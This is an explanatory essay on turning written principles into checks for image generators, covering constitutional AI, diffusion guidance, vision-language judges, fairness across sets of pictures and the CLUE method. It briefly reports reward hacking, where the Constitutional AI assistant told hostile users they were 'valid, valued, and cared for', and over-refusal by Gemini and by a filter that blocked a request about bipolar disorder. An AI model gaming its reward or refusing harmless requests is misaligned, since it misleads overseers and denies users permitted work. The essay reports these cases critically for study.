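# Writing principles for image generators when the harm is hard to put into words

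## How written principles reach an image generator

An image generator is a model that makes pictures from a written prompt or edits pictures that a user supplies. These models became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. Because they can depict a massacre that never happened or put a classmate's face on a naked body, companies publish content policies on what users may not make. People cannot check every picture against these policies, so other AI models do much of the checking.

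A *principle* is a sentence in ordinary language about what a model should or should not produce, and a *constitution* is the full list of principles. The *judge* is a model that receives some text and one or two pictures, and outputs whether a picture breaks a principle or which of two pictures is better. Developers use *AI feedback* when they train another model on these verdicts instead of human labels.

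The kind of harm affects how much of a picture's harm people can describe in written principles, and how much of that description AI feedback can pass on to a generator. Some harm is never successfully described, some can be described but does not show in the picture, and some is plainly visible but the judge overlooks it.

### Constitutional AI

The method began with text. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wanted to train a harmless chat assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then tell the model to identify ways in which its answer is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal".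 The model writes a critique that mentions the neighbor's privacy and the law. The researchers then ask for a rewrite, and the new answer advises against breaking into the wifi.

Bai and colleagues ran this loop four times on each of about 183,000 prompts, picking one of 16 principles at random each time. They then trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

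After the rewriting stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate language model received them as options A and B, along with a principle, such as to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities it gave to A and B became the label. The researchers used these labels, and about 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness, to train a preference model that scores answers. Reinforcement learning then pushed the assistant towards answers with high scores. People still judged helpfulness, and the researchers wrote the principles (in a "fairly ad hoc" way, by their own account), so only the harm labels came from a language model.

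Crowdworkers who compared answers side by side found the final assistant much less harmful than assistants trained on human labels for harm, and not much less helpful. Some of the smaller findings matter more for pictures. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten answers were generally less harmful, and skipping the critique made almost no difference in large models. A plausible written reason is therefore weak evidence that the reason improved the answer. Adding principles did not noticeably improve the harmlessness scores of the rewritten answers, though the researchers expected a longer list to produce more varied answers. When training went on too long, the assistant began to tell people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. This is an early case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without achieving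 what the score was meant to measure.

Anthropic wrote in *Constitutional AI*, a two-page summary from April 2023, that the method does not replace robust testing before deployment. A constitution can also be used without training a model on it. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and Haque (2026) have an already trained language model draft an answer, then reason over the principles before settling on a final one. They report that this helped most with rare but serious violations.

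### From noise and a prompt to a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a real picture and mix it with random noise in a known proportion:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and the two weights shift from all picture to all noise as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Developers train a neural network to predict the noise in the mixture. They can then run the process backwards. They start from pure noise, let the network predict what to remove, remove a little, and repeat. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a refinement from coarse to fine, with structure and detail growing more coherent as the noise is removed. Many newer generators use a variant called flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction from noise to picture,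 but they still work in a loop of small steps.

The prompt enters at every step. A text encoder turns it into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning, and the network predicts the noise twice, once with this embedding and once without any prompt. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. In the notation of Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, the corrected prediction is

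$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + \omega\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)]$$

where $z_t$ is the half-finished picture, $c$ the prompt, $\varnothing$ the empty prompt and $\omega$ the strength of the push.

Qwen-Image-2.0, a current system that Alibaba's model team presented in May (Qwen, 2026), has the same parts in larger form. A vision-language model reads the prompt and any picture that comes with it. A large network then removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder expands the result into pixels. The generator never has to state in words what it is drawing. A critic can read a language model's answer as it is produced and stop it halfway, whereas a half-finished diffusion picture is an array of noisy numbers.

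### How a model reads a picture

CLIP is the method that takes the least compute to compare a picture with a sentence. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it at OpenAI on 400 million pictures with their captions, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It has two encoders, one for pictures and one for text, which turn both into embeddings, or lists of numbers, in the same space. Training on batches of pictures and captions moves the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of all other pairings apart. After training, the angle between the embeddings of a picture and a text is used to score how well they match, with a smaller angle meaning a better match.

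That score captures what is in a picture well, but captures poorly how those things relate to one another. "A man watching a child with a rifle" and "a child watching a man with a rifle" contain the same words, so a system that treats them as an unordered bag cannot tell the two scenes apart. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) traces this weakness to the matching of pictures with text, since each encoder on its own does keep information about which attribute belongs to which object.

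Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, proved that better training cannot remove the problem completely. Under their definitions, an embedding space that represents basic content correctly cannot also correctly represent which attribute belongs to which object, where things are, or what a sentence denies. They first show that the best embedding for a picture of two objects is a blend of the embeddings for each object alone. The failure on negation is a particular problem for anyone writing principles, since most principles are prohibitions. Kang and colleagues mention search engines built on CLIP that return yellow coats for the query "not a yellow coat". The proof covers scores that come from a single angle between two embeddings, but not models that process picture and text together, although many of those contain a CLIP-like encoder.

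Developers use vision-language models as judges. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines three open models of this kind. In each, an encoder divides the picture into 576 small squares and turns every square into an embedding. A connector converts these embeddings into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted picture and the written question as one sequence and answers in text. A developer can therefore give the model a whole principle, with its conditions and exceptions, which is impossible with a CLIP score alone.

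In the wifi example, a text model criticizing an answer can quote the line that recommends the app. A model judging a picture has no line to quote, so it works from its own conversion of the pixels. That conversion serves as a description even if the model never writes one out, and the model's verdict can't account for anything the description omits.

Li and colleagues measured how the connector changes a picture's embeddings. In two of their models it reduces the number of embeddings, from 576 to 144 in Qwen2.5-VL and to 64 in Idefics2. The researchers compared each picture's nearest neighbors, the pictures with the most similar embeddings, before and after the connector. About half of the neighbors changed in LLaVA and Idefics2, and nearly 90% in Qwen2.5-VL. Not all of this change was harmful. When the researchers searched a collection of bird photographs for similar pictures, the connector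 made the results worse in LLaVA and Idefics2, but in Qwen2.5-VL it raised the share of correct first hits from 4% to 11%.

Their other test is closer to what a judge does. They tried to reconstruct each square's original embedding from the connector's output, and large reconstruction errors helped predict wrong answers. Asked for the fifth number in one photograph, LLaVA wrongly answered "18", and several squares containing the right answer were among the worst reconstructed.

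*SafeCap* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested written descriptions of pictures. Vision-language models answered questions about pictures, some of them dangerous, and then a text-only language model answered the same questions using only the first model's caption. For the two vision-language models with instruction training, the average score over five safety tests fell from 57 to 39 and from 51 to 39 when the text-only model answered instead. For the two base models, which lack that training, it rose by about four points. The text-only model had its own safety training, so these changes reflect both that training and the information missing from the captions. Scores on ordinary questions about what a picture shows fell in all four cases. The tests measured answers to users, not verdicts on generated pictures, but the same problem applies, because a model that sees only a caption can't object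 to a knife the caption omits. Training can improve the captions. Ma and colleagues rewarded one base model for captions that led the text-only model to the same view of the risk, as well as for safe and useful answers, and its safety average rose by 19 points when it wrote a caption before answering.

Revision also works differently for images. In Bai and colleagues' work, the assistant could write the better answer itself, and that answer was then used for training. A text model acting as judge can describe what is wrong with a picture, but a generator has to draw the revised picture and may get it wrong again.

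### Four places where a principle can act

Developers can apply a principle to the prompt, the generation process, the finished picture or the generator's training. Companies that host their own generators, such as OpenAI, combine several of these methods.

**The prompt.** A language model can compare the text of a request with a principle, much as in constitutional AI, and the system can then refuse the request or rewrite it. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) rewrites prompts with help from a classifier for "not safe for work" content. Checking the prompt takes little compute because it happens before any image is generated. However, harmless words can produce a harmful picture. Kil and colleagues give the example of "a dark exchange in an alley", which a generator may well turn into a drug deal. The words are also only part of the request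 when a user uploads a photograph for editing.

**The generation process.** A safety method can use the guidance formula in reverse and subtract a push towards something unwanted. The formula takes a sentence only as an embedding, and Kil and colleagues argue that one embedding is too coarse for a category such as sexual content, which covers nudity, sexual acts and suggestive poses. A push strong enough to remove the harm also spoils the rest of the picture. Their own method splits each category into families and gives every family some keywords, example pictures and a safe counterpart ("clothed person" for "naked body"). During generation it checks whether the picture is drifting towards the category, finds the region responsible and steers it towards the counterpart. In their tests this beat every other method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Simple sets of material with little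 more than labels also worked well, so the results don't show that the example pictures supplied what words could not.

A judge can apply the full wording of a principle to the finished picture. Stable Diffusion came with a simple checker for finished pictures. This check happens only after the generator has done its work, and a checker that only passes or blocks pictures can't repair one that is almost acceptable.

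Developers can remove pictures from the generator's training data before training starts, as Qwen does with a filter for sexual and other inappropriate material in the first training stage. They can alter a finished model so that it no longer draws a certain concept. They can also train the model further on a judge's verdicts, used either as preference pairs or as a reward. A preference pair is two pictures for one prompt, with one marked as better, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on these pairs without a separate scoring model. A reward is a score that reinforcement learning trains the model to raise. Qwen used rewards for Qwen-Image-2.0, and the ones it lists cover looks, fidelity to the prompt, portraits, instruction following and consistency, but not avoiding harm.

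Training matters most when a company releases the model's weights, because anyone who runs the model themselves can delete the filters around it. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for changing the model itself. It cites a count of 40.6 million images on Civitai, a platform for open image models, where the share flagged as unsafe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Changes to the weights last longer than a filter, but retraining can bring an erased concept back, so Zheng and colleagues don't claim to stop attackers who retrain the model.

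### Counting a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge checks 1,000 pictures, of which 100 break a rule.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Picture breaks a rule | 80 | 20 |
| Picture is acceptable | 40 | 860 |

*Recall* is the share of violating pictures that the judge catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged pictures that violate a rule, here 80 of 120, or 67%. *F1* is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here 0.73, and it is low if either of them is low. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for each class. The acceptable pictures have an F1 of 0.97, so macro-F1 is 0.85, which makes the judge look better than the F1 for violating pictures does.

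*Over-blocking* means refusing or removing acceptable pictures. If the service deletes everything the judge flags, it removes 40 of 900 harmless pictures, or 4.4%. Little of this shows in overall accuracy. The judge classifies 94% of the pictures correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would still get 90% right.

Precision also depends on how common violations are. On a service where only 10 pictures in 1,000 break a rule, the same judge catches 8 of them and still flags about 44 harmless ones, so its precision drops from 67% to 15%. Violations are usually far more common in test sets than in ordinary traffic, so precision measured on a test set is a poor guide to precision in ordinary traffic.

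None of these measures assesses the quality of acceptable pictures. Kil and colleagues found that two widely used yes-or-no classifiers, NudeNet and Q16, often pass the meaningless noise that a generator produces when a safety method has broken it, so a broken generator looks very safe. Their own evaluation uses a vision-language model to label each image as safe, partly harmful, fully harmful, or not relevant. The "not relevant" label keeps these failures from counting as successes.

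## What a rule must know to catch each kind of visual harm

Three pictures show the same kitchen knife. In the first, it lies on a chopping board. In the second, someone raises it at a person. The third shows the same scene as the second, but the person has the face of the user's real neighbor. Few people would object to the first picture, and many who would accept the second as a still from a thriller would object to the third. A rule based only on whether a picture contains a knife would treat all three the same way.

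People who say that a visual harm can't be put into words may mean quite different problems, and a longer rule solves only some of them. The harm can lie in a thing that has a name, in a matter of degree, in the relation between harmless things, in facts outside the picture, or in a pattern across many pictures.

### Named things and matters of degree

A severed hand is either in the picture or not, and a rule can name it in two words. If the judge misses it, rewording the rule won't help much, and the developer needs a judge that is better at recognizing what an image shows. A knife on a chopping board is just as easy to name, but a ban on knives would also remove ordinary cooking pictures.

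Many pictures fall between a cook using a knife on a chopping board and a person attacking someone with one, and these are harder to classify. A cook who turns to a guest with the knife still in hand is harmless. As the knife rises, the guest gets closer and the cook's expression hardens, the scene at some point becomes a threat, though few people could say exactly where. Gore and sexual suggestiveness have the same problem.

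The U.S. Supreme Court faced the problem of defining a visual harm in 1964, in *Jacobellis v. Ohio*. Ohio had convicted Nico Jacobellis, who managed a movie theater in Cleveland Heights, for showing the French film *The Lovers*. The state objected almost entirely to one love scene. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the Constitution allowed criminal obscenity laws to punish only "hard-core pornography". He declined to define the term and said he might never manage to, "but I know it when I see it", and this film was not it. Six justices voted to overturn the conviction. They wrote four separate opinions, none with more than two supporters, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case.

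The opinions of Stewart's colleagues suggest that better wording can help a rule with matters of degree, although his remark sounds like proof that some harms can't be described. Chief Justice Earl Warren, who dissented from the U.S. Supreme Court majority, asked who could define "hard core pornography" any more clearly than "obscenity", the equally vague term it had replaced. Justice Arthur Goldberg, however, gave a reason that others could check. He found the love scene so "fragmentary and fleeting" that only a forewarned audience would notice anything questionable. A rule can likewise mention visible facts, such as how long a scene lasts, what it uncovers and how far a knife is from a throat. Such wording helps only up to a point, because people judge the same material differently. Justice John Marshall Harlan thought that these cases ultimately depend on how the material "happens to strike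 the minds of jurors or judges".

### Harmless parts, harmful together

The second knife picture contains a knife and two people, none of them objectionable on their own. The harm is that one person is pointing the knife at the other. That is easy to write down ("a person threatening another with a weapon"), so the difficulty is mostly in getting the judge to recognize the relation as well as the objects. CLIP-style scores are weakest at recognizing relations.

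A judge can also get such cases right by reacting to only one of the parts. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) describes a test for this in vision-language models that answer users. The test uses 167 pairs of a picture and a request, each harmless alone and harmful together. Every pair appears in four versions: unchanged, with the picture replaced, with the request replaced, and with both replaced. A well-aligned model refuses only the unchanged version.

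A developer could test a knife rule in the same way, with pictures of a knife raised at a person, a knife raised over a watermelon, and a wooden spoon raised at or over each. A judge that flags the knife over the watermelon has learned to react to knives. Picture tests also need a control that shows a knife and people but no harm, such as a cook slicing bread beside a guest. A judge that only lists objects would give this picture and the attack the same verdict. Individually harmless parts can also be spread over several pictures, as in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026).

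### Facts outside the picture

A judge may see every detail of the third knife picture and still not know enough to tell whether it is harmful. To recognize the neighbor, it would need to know what he looks like. Even then, it couldn't tell from the picture whether he agreed to play the victim in a friend's horror film or whether the user plans to send it to him as a threat.

Warren similarly argued that courts judging obscenity must consider how people use material as well as the words and pictures themselves. A technical treatise on pornography might be inoffensive in most settings and "obscene" when someone sells it to children. A caption can likewise turn an ordinary photograph of a man into an accusation. Even with a perfectly clear rule, the judge in these cases needs more information, such as the caption, the intended audience or a record of consent.

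### Harm across many pictures

Suppose a user asks for a photo of a scientist and gets a man in a lab coat. Nothing is wrong with that picture. But if a hundred such requests produce 95 men, the generator is biased toward showing scientists as men, and a judge that looks at the pictures one by one has no reason to reject any of them.

This is close to what happens in practice. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, using prompts that didn't mention gender. A face classifier labeled 76% of the people as men. Women make up 48% of scientists in US workforce data but only 1% to 18% of the generated ones, depending on the version. Even in ten occupations where women have historically been the majority, 58% of the pictures showed men. In one version, 31% of hair stylists were women, compared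 with 92% in the workforce.

Newer versions of Stable Diffusion weren't steadily better. The share of men was 77% in the two oldest versions, 81% in the third and 70% in the fourth. All four are old by now. In five heavily stereotyped occupations, a newer commercial model, GPT-image-1, produced 69% men where the Stable Diffusion models produced 85%, though that comparison rests on only 100 pictures. The numbers are good evidence that the problem exists, but they don't measure its size in today's leading generators.

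A short formula shows why the judge can't find this skew in single pictures. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, score a set of pictures by how many groups appear in it at least once. If each picture shows one group, the expected score is

$$\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left[1-(1-q_d)^k\right]$$

where $D$ is the number of groups, $q_d$ the chance that a picture shows group $d$, and $k$ the number of pictures in the set. For a single picture, $k=1$, the terms shrink to $q_d$, and these always add up to 1. A generator that draws 95% men gets the same score as one that draws 50%. With two pictures, the skewed generator scores about 1.1 and the balanced one 1.5. A developer could tell a single-picture judge to prefer women, but the judge would have no way of knowing when to stop. In a toy experiment with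 nine groups, Onoda and colleagues rewarded one group in this way, and the model concentrated on that group.

They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to show a range of people, using five broad categories of perceived race. They measured balance on a scale from 0, where only one category appears, to 1, where all are equally common. According to a classifier not used in training, the original model scored 0.49. Training that scored each picture on its own raised the balance to 0.52, and training that scored pictures as a set raised it to 0.77.

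However, the 0.77 figure pools pictures from 200 prompts. All five categories appeared among the 16 pictures for a single prompt only 19% of the time. That was up from 9% before training, but a perfectly even generator would reach 86%. A user who asks for one occupation would still often get a narrow range of people, so the rule has to specify which set of pictures it applies to.

### Writing a rule about a set

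A rule about a set of pictures could read: "For each occupation on this list, if the prompt doesn't state a gender, the share of women among 400 pictures must be within ten percentage points of their share in the national workforce." The rule is an ordinary sentence, but checking it requires counting the women in the pictures for each occupation.

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026) reviews research on fairness in image generators. It finds that researchers usually report a skew, or measure the distance from some ideal, without saying how much deviation is acceptable. Smith and colleagues want a rule to include both a target and a threshold for passing or failing.

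The two most common targets are equal shares and real-world shares, and they can conflict. Women make up only 4% of US car mechanics, so a generator that draws every mechanic as a man would pass under the real-world target but fail badly under the equal one. Real-world shares also depend on who is counted. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown had to combine janitors, 29% of whom are women, with maids and housekeepers, 89% of whom are, and they settled on 46%. A developer who counted only one of these groups would be enforcing a very different target under the same written rule.

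The threshold determines how many pictures the check needs. With 100 pictures per occupation, Gupta and Brown's margin of error was almost ten percentage points. Smith and colleagues mention an earlier study in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five points of US workforce figures. It takes about 400 pictures per occupation just to get the margin of error down to five points.

The choice of prompts matters too. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, tested eight generators on neutral prompts and on prompts with loaded words such as "aggressive", "poor" and "professional". They measured variety by normalized entropy,

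$$h = \frac{-\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c}{\log C}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of pictures in category $c$ and $C$ is the number of categories. It is 1 when all categories are equally common and 0 when only one appears. They combined the values for gender, age and race so that a good result on one could not make up for a bad result on another. SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, had the best score of all eight on neutral prompts, 0.82, but only 0.29 near the bottom of its results for loaded words. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.69 and 0.67. A developer who tested only "a photo of a person" would have chosen SDXL as the fairest model.

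Entropy is also a lenient measure. The overall split in Gupta and Brown's pictures, 76% men and 24% women, has an entropy of 0.79 but scores only 0.47 on the balance scale that Onoda and colleagues use. With a threshold of 0.7, the split would pass on entropy and fail on the balance scale.

To train a generator on such a rule, developers have to turn the verdict on a set into scores for single pictures. Chen and colleagues do this by counting. In a set of nine men and one woman, each picture of a man gets a negative score and the picture of the woman gets a positive one. If the numbers were reversed, the same picture of a man would get the positive score. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) describes scoring a picture by how the match between generated and real pictures changes when that picture is left out.

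All these methods can count only the groups that someone has listed, and they rely on classifiers that guess gender or race from a face. They also miss people who never appear because the system refused the request. Smith and colleagues mention a user who asked for a photo of a person with bipolar disorder and was told that the request might violate the content policy. Only a comparison across many requests would show whether a safety filter keeps certain people out of pictures, because a single refusal may look like caution.

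### Gemini and the blanket instruction

Adding a request for diversity to every prompt is much simpler than scoring sets of pictures. But the generator draws each picture without seeing the others, so the instruction can shift the odds but cannot set a particular mix. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tried this with five generators in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* and had people label the results. The table gives the share of women in the pictures with and without the instruction.

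| Generator | Software engineers | CEOs |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 60% → 100% | 70% → 100% |
| Imagen 4.0 | 0% → 90% | 50% → 90% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0% → 43% | 56% → 33% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0% → 30% | 0% → 60% |
| Grok-2 Image | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% |

Each figure comes from about ten pictures, so small differences mean little. But the large changes are hard to explain by chance, and several replaced one uniform set with another. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, for example, drew only white nurses before the instruction and only Black nurses after it.

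In February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate pictures of people. Within weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate images, including Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings (Gizmodo, 2024), and complaining that Gemini refused to draw white people. On February 22, Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Google had paused the feature.

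The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that users who ask for football players or someone walking a dog may well want a range of people. Google had tuned Gemini to show that range, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

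Raghavan stated the missing exception in one sentence, saying that Gemini should follow the request when a user names a specific type of person or a particular cultural or historical setting. Better wording would have helped but not been enough, because applying the exception also requires knowing who was present at a historical event.

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how accurately DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion drew 756 groups of people from real historical events, with and without instructions to make the pictures diverse. They couldn't include Gemini because it no longer drew people. For each picture, they checked which of seven racial groups appeared and compared this with a record based on Wikipedia. Even without a diversity instruction, DALL-E 3 was right only about 65% of the time. With either of two diversity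 instructions, this fell to about 56%. When a language model first looked up the facts and added them to the prompt, accuracy rose to 69%, which more than made up for the drop.

### Whose judgment counts

People often disagree about which pictures are harmful, although the argument so far has assumed that they agree and only struggle to explain it to a machine. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents the DIVE dataset, the largest study of this disagreement for generated pictures. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, recruited 637 people in 30 groups of roughly equal size, formed by combining two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups. Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 pairs of prompts and generated pictures, and rated on five-point scales how harmful each picture was to them and how harmful they thought others would find it. Every pair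 received 20 to 30 or more ratings.

Overall agreement was 0.24, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The researchers wanted to know who disagrees with whom, so they chose pairs on which earlier raters had been split. The figure therefore overstates ordinary disagreement.

Differences between groups were real but small. When raters judged harm to themselves, the probability that a woman gave a higher rating than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters, and 0.503 for the youngest compared with the oldest. The gaps narrowed when people estimated the harm to others. Black raters of the youngest generation were the most cohesive group, agreeing with one another about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else. For most groups that ratio was close to 1. Age, gender and ethnicity are therefore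 weak predictors of which pictures a person will object to.

Small average differences between groups of raters can still change which pictures get flagged. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a typical safety review by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 pictures in the bias category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups would each probably have flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters would have passed. A company that averages a handful of ratings may never notice these cases.

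Existing checks were also weakest on bias. In that category, 68% of the pictures passed all three checks (trained policy raters and two automatic safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma), compared with 38% of the sexually explicit pictures and 35% of the violent ones. The policy raters' results are partly due to the selection, which favored pictures that most of them had passed. That doesn't explain the classifiers' results, and they also missed many bias pictures that the diverse raters considered harmful.

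Asking a judge to answer as the missing raters would didn't work well. When a small vision-language model was told to answer as, for example, an Asian woman of a certain generation, the correlation between its ratings and the real group's rose from 0.02 to 0.23. Adding example ratings didn't consistently help. A stronger model might do better, but a developer would still need real ratings to find out.

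A single constitution has to settle these disagreements, even if it never mentions them. The justices in the Jacobellis case also split over this. William Brennan wanted one national standard for obscenity, while Warren thought that no provable national standard existed and that communities should apply their own. Whoever writes a principle must similarly decide whether a picture breaks the rule because the average rater objects or because the people it depicts do. A developer could also leave part of the choice to users by tuning the generator to their individual limits, but that wouldn't help a neighbor who never used the service. More precise wording can get every judge to apply the same standard, but it can't show that the standard is right.

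## Turning a principle into conditions a model can check

A rule against "suggestive" poses leaves the judge to decide what counts as suggestive. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues at Meta and Rutgers University tried to replace such rules with small factual questions that a vision-language model can answer with yes or no. Their method, CLUE, needs no human labels or training, so a company that changes a rule only has to run the new wording through the same steps.

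### Rewording the rules

CLUE first has a language model explain how objective each rule in the constitution is and score it from 1 to 10. The model rewrites any rule that scores below 9 until it reaches 9, and the developer can still adjust details such as numbers. A rule reworded to depend on visible facts rather than taste is called an *objectified rule*. The paper's constitution has 14 rules, nine on nudity and sexual suggestion and five on injury and death. Four of them changed as follows.

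| Banned in the original rule | Score | Banned in the objectified rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in swimwear or underwear with their legs spread suggestively | 6 | The same, with the legs more than 90 degrees apart | 9 |
| A person lying on a bed next to someone | 7 | Two people lying on a bed and touching | 9 |
| Bending over in a way that accentuates the buttocks | 7 | Bending at the waist with the buttocks level with the torso or higher | 9 |
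| Bloody injuries that look shocking and seem likely to cause imminent death | 7 | Bloody injuries severe enough to indicate imminent death | 9 |

The first three rewrites describe something that a person could point to or measure. The fourth drops the word "shocking" but still requires a guess about whether someone will die. The scores are also inconsistent. The ban on pictures of people taking a shower or bath scored 10 in the first version of the constitution and 9 in the second, though its wording didn't change. A score of 9 means that a language model rated the rule as objective, but two people might still apply it differently.

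### Splitting a rule into preconditions

Checking every picture against all 14 rules would be slow, so CLUE first uses CLIP to compare the picture with the text of each rule and drops the rules with low similarity. In the researchers' tests, this removed 67% of the rules and kept 96.6% of those the pictures violated. The remaining 3.4% never reached the judge, so no later step could catch those violations. CLIP's trouble with relations matters less here than in a final verdict, because the filter only has to drop rules that are probably irrelevant, such as a rule about burning bodies when the picture is a beach photograph.

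A language model then splits each rule into *preconditions*, simple yes-or-no conditions that the judge can check one at a time. The rule on fatal injuries becomes:

- people are visible, or animals are visible; **and**
- at least one of them has open, bleeding wounds; **and**
- the wounds look bad enough to kill within a short time.

A picture violates the rule only if it meets every precondition. A soldier with a bandaged arm meets the first but not the second, and a boxer with a bleeding nose meets the first two but not the third. The language model writes this chain of preconditions once, and the judge can use it for every later picture.

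Splitting the rules raised accuracy modestly, from 82.7% to 87.4% with InternVL2-8B as the judge and from 82.2% to 86.2% with LLaVA-v1.6-34B. The paper also shows a picture that GPT-4o misjudged all ten times under a complex rule, although the model answered the question about the precondition correctly.

### Correcting the judge's habits

CLUE doesn't simply accept the judge's answer to each question. It reads off the probabilities that the judge gives to the words "Yes" and "No" and turns them into a score,

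$$M(x,c)=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

where $x$ is the picture and $c$ the precondition. The obvious approach is to treat any score above 0.5 as a yes. But the largest judge in the study, InternVL2-76B, scored below 0.5 on the question about fatal injuries for a large share of the pictures that showed them. Wang and colleagues think the model had learned from its training data that such scenes are very unlikely, and leaned towards "No" whatever the picture contained.

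Judges also report things that aren't in the image. InternVL2-8B reported an animal with a slit throat when there was only blood on the ground and on the animal's legs. A judge may likewise wrongly infer from a bare chest that a person's buttocks are bare, since the two often appear together in training pictures.

CLUE's first correction is to ask the same question without any picture. Call the score for that $b$. With the default settings, the precondition counts as met if

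$$M(x,c) > b + 0.8\,(1-b)$$

and as not met if $M(x,c) < 0.7\,b$. Suppose the judge scores 0.2 on the fatal-injury question when it sees nothing. A picture then needs more than 0.84 for a yes and less than 0.14 for a no. A picture that scores 0.4 would have been a no under the simple cutoff, but here the question stays open. The correction therefore works partly by stopping the judge from dismissing a picture too early.

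The second correction deals with misleading surroundings. A language model names the central object in the precondition, and an object detector looks for it in the picture. CLUE removes the region containing the object and repeats the question. If the score drops by more than 0.6, the "Yes" depended on the object, and CLUE accepts it. If the score hardly changes, the blood on the ground may have produced the "Yes", and CLUE leaves the question undecided. CLUE skips this comparison when the detector's confidence is low.

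For questions that are still open, the judge reasons in writing and then summarizes its verdict and reasons in a fixed format. With InternVL2-8B, the judge did this about 1.2 times per picture.

When the researchers removed the corrected probabilities, InternVL2-8B's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 66.6%, a much larger drop than when they removed the preconditions. Removing only the comparison with the central region lowered recall from 91.2% to 90.5%, so most of the benefit presumably comes from asking the question without a picture. Good wording helps little if the judge's answer depends mostly on the question rather than the picture.

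CLUE took 22 seconds per picture with its fastest judge model on one data-center chip, and 102 seconds with its largest on four chips. To reduce this time, Wang and colleagues suggest using CLUE's verdicts to train a smaller model that answers in one step.

### What the test measured

The researchers found no public set of pictures labeled according to objective rules, so they made one. For each rule, they wrote short prompts for violating pictures and for "borderline safe" ones, had a language model vary them, and gave the results to an image generator. After removing poor pictures, they had about 700 of each kind.

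| Judge | Accuracy with the whole constitution at once | Accuracy with CLUE | Safe pictures that CLUE flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 68.0% | 86.3% | 16% |
| InternVL2-8B | 65.9% | 87.4% | 16% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 66.6% | 86.2% | 21% |
| InternVL2-76B | 85.5% | 94.8% | 6% |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall. For the largest judge, CLUE's main improvement was in recall, which rose from 79.7% to 95.9%. The smaller judges still flagged between a sixth and a fifth of the acceptable pictures. All four models are from 2024, so the gap may be smaller for current ones.

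The posture rule gives the clearest evidence for rewording. The judge was right 74% of the time when the rule used the word "suggestive" and 98% when it used "90 degrees". But the researchers generated 50 violating and 50 safe pictures for each version of the rule, so part of the difference may come from the pictures. The safe pictures also weren't very borderline. Their prompts describe someone standing casually in swim trunks, someone sitting on a mat with their knees slightly apart, and someone sitting cross-legged in shorts. Telling these poses from a split doesn't show that the judge can tell 85 degrees from 95.

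The researchers generated the violating pictures from the objectified rules, so a picture counts as unsafe in this test if it matches a rule. They did not ask people whether the pictures were harmful. The 94.8% therefore measures how well CLUE follows its constitution, and it would be just as high if the constitution were bad.

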